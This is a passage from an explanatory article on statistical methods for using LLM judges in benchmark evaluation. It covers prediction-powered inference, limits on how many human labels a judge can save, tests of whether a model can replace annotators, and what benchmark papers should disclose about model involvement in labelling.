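The sample also has to be random, so a builder can't use disagreements picked out for review. The calculation treats the human labels as correct, so it adjusts for where the judge differs from the annotators but not for the annotators' own mistakes. If annotators misread a definition on 5% of the answers, the corrected score contains that error too.

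The builder can improve the estimate by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. Chen and colleagues describe a version with a weight λ:

corrected score = people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. In the example, the best λ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 70.7% and lowers the standard error to 1.6 points. Without the judge, it would take about 800 human labels, rather than 500, to get the same precision.

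An older approach, the Rogan–Gladen correction, was developed to estimate how common a disease is. It uses the sample to find how often the judge passes good answers (330 of 350) and fails bad ones (95 of 150), then adjusts the judge's 78% pass rate accordingly. The result, 71.7%, is similar, but its standard error is about 2.6 points by Chen and colleagues' formula, which is larger than the error from using the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller error than the Rogan–Gladen correction for pass-or-fail verdicts.

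The amount of human work needed to rank models depends on whether people grade answers or label the items themselves. If they grade answers, as in this example, they need a new sample for each model, because a judge may score one model too high and another too low. If they label the items, the same sample can be used for all the models. The builder scores each model against the machine-made answer key on the large set, then corrects that score by the difference between the model's scores under the human and machine keys on the sample.

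The method is already in practical use. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search, where people judge single documents but the score is for a whole page of results. It reports tests on a public benchmark and in a live product. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with several extensions. One lets the builder send people more of the items that the judge labels with low confidence, as long as the calculation accounts for each item's chance of selection. The same paper warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a builder who keeps adding human labels until one model leads can't rely on it.

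### The limit on savings

Better judges would help, but there is a limit to how much human work they can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define a method's efficiency as the factor by which it multiplies the value of the human labels. In the example with the best weight, this factor is 1.6. They prove that no unbiased method that works from random samples of pass-or-fail verdicts can do better than

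efficiency ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts on the tested model's answers. This limit holds however many verdicts the judge gives. Ten million cheap verdicts can't make up for a weak correlation.

The second part of the proof concerns the strongest models. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, then ρ² can't exceed one half. The efficiency is therefore at most 2, which means the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

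For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100 answers. If the judge wrongly passes five bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, only five of the ten answers it flags as bad are bad. It is right 90% of the time but is a poor guide to where the model fails. The efficiency is at most 1.25, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a fifth.

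If the judge in this example passed 90% of the answers at random, it would still agree with people 82% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed. A paper that uses this method should therefore report the correlation, or the standard error with and without the judge, as well as the agreement rate.

The limit of 2 has several exceptions:

- The judge may be better than the tested model. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit rises to 4.
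- Judging may be much easier than answering. This could apply when the judge has a detailed rubric written by an expert, and it is probably the most important exception for benchmarks like ProfBench.
- The builder may divide the items into groups and sample each group separately, although Dorner and colleagues found that at the frontier this rarely improved efficiency by more than a factor of 2 either.

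The savings in their experiments were mostly smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the efficiency stayed below 2 unless a leading model judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below 2. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' answers, the efficiency came close to 2 for some models when GPT-4 was the judge but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review rarely found gains above 50%.

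The theorem still applies even though those judges are now old, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model under test. A new model that beats all others has no better model to judge it. Today's judges can save far more human labels when they test small or cheap models, which many companies also want to compare.

Dorner and colleagues note that a builder could also use a small sample of expert labels to correct a large set of crowdworker labels, but that the reduction in expert labels would be limited in the same way if the crowdworkers were less accurate than the model being evaluated.

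### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Builders who want to stop using annotators for part of the work need a way to decide whether a model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that all of them have labelled. It works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
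2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well, f, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well, h.
4. Count a win for the model if f is significantly greater than h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

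Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items the model and the annotator tie on 80, the model does better on 8 and the annotator does better on 12. Then f is 0.88 and h is 0.92. The model clearly wins with an ε of 0.2 but doesn't win with an ε of 0.1. The allowance is largest for experts because they are expensive, so a builder who replaces experts accepts a bigger possible loss of quality than one who replaces crowdworkers. For a benchmark meant to separate leading models, it seems the allowance should be smallest for experts.

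On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested could pass with at least one form of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. When rating photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which large projects seldom arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with at least three human labels each and calculates how well those labels agree. It then replaces one human label per item with the model's and recalculates the agreement. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60 among people, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The model passes if the increase stays within this limit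 in at least 95% of the draws.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), though this figure is probably slightly high because each model had five chances to pass. Success depended mainly on the task, so a benchmark builder can't assume that a model that replaced people well in one project will do so in the next.

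Both tests need unaided labels because they compare the model with people who are supposed to have worked independently. As in the earlier copying example, annotators who copy a model agree with it more than with one another, which helps the model pass regardless of its accuracy. If three annotators copied a coin flip on half of the items, the coin flip would match each of them 75% of the time, while they would match each other 67.5% of the time. With 100 items, the coin flip would comfortably pass Calderon and colleagues' test.

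Poor annotators also make the test easy to pass. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report inter-annotator agreement, and to use a small ε and more items when agreement is low. Omar and colleagues recommend their version of the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Almaghout and colleagues, who compared people and models on translation errors in a similar way, acknowledge that low agreement among their annotators limits what they can conclude from the comparison.

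A model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect result on Calderon and colleagues' test, so passing is weak evidence that a model can represent a minority of annotators. When that matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators. Passing also doesn't show that a model's errors are harmless in a ranking, where they still favour related models.

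For expert benchmarks, the test may take more time than it saves. If three experts each wrote rubrics for 50 tasks, at 15 hours per task, the test would take 2,250 hours, more than ProfBench's annotators spent on the whole benchmark. The test is better suited to grading, because ProfBench already has marks from three experts for 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, which is more than enough to run it.

### What a benchmark paper should disclose

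All of these designs depend on a record of what the model did. "Human-verified" and "expert-written" don't give readers enough to judge whether a ranking is fair. They need to know which model took part, at which stage, on which items, and what the annotators saw. Most of this fits in a short table. For *WhoSaidIt*, it would look something like this:

| Stage | Model | Items | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
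| Writing the labelling rules | GPT-4o | Up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples per attribute and language | Experts saw the model's summaries and edited them into rules |
| Choosing the texts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A larger set with older labels | Annotators saw only the chosen texts |
| First label | None | All chosen texts | The text and the rules |
| Expert review | A language model, to find disagreements | A random sample and some of the disagreements | The expert saw disputed cases after the first label |

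The table shows that people made the first labels without model help and that one of the ranked models had helped choose the texts. A single sentence about "human-LLM collaboration" would leave out both facts.

The paper should give the exact version of each model used, because companies often update a model without renaming it. If annotators saw a model's suggestions, the paper should also report how many they changed. If there is also a sample labeled without suggestions, the paper should report how the builder selected it and how models' scores differ between the two sets. If the builder banned annotators from using models, the paper should say so and describe any checks for model use. Calderon and colleagues recommend also reporting the annotators' expertise, training and guidelines, without which an agreement figure is hard to interpret.

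It is best to publish which model made each suggestion, next to the item's first and final labels. The builder can't know which models people will want to compare in two years. With this record, later researchers can recalculate the ranking without items labeled with help from a model related to one being compared.
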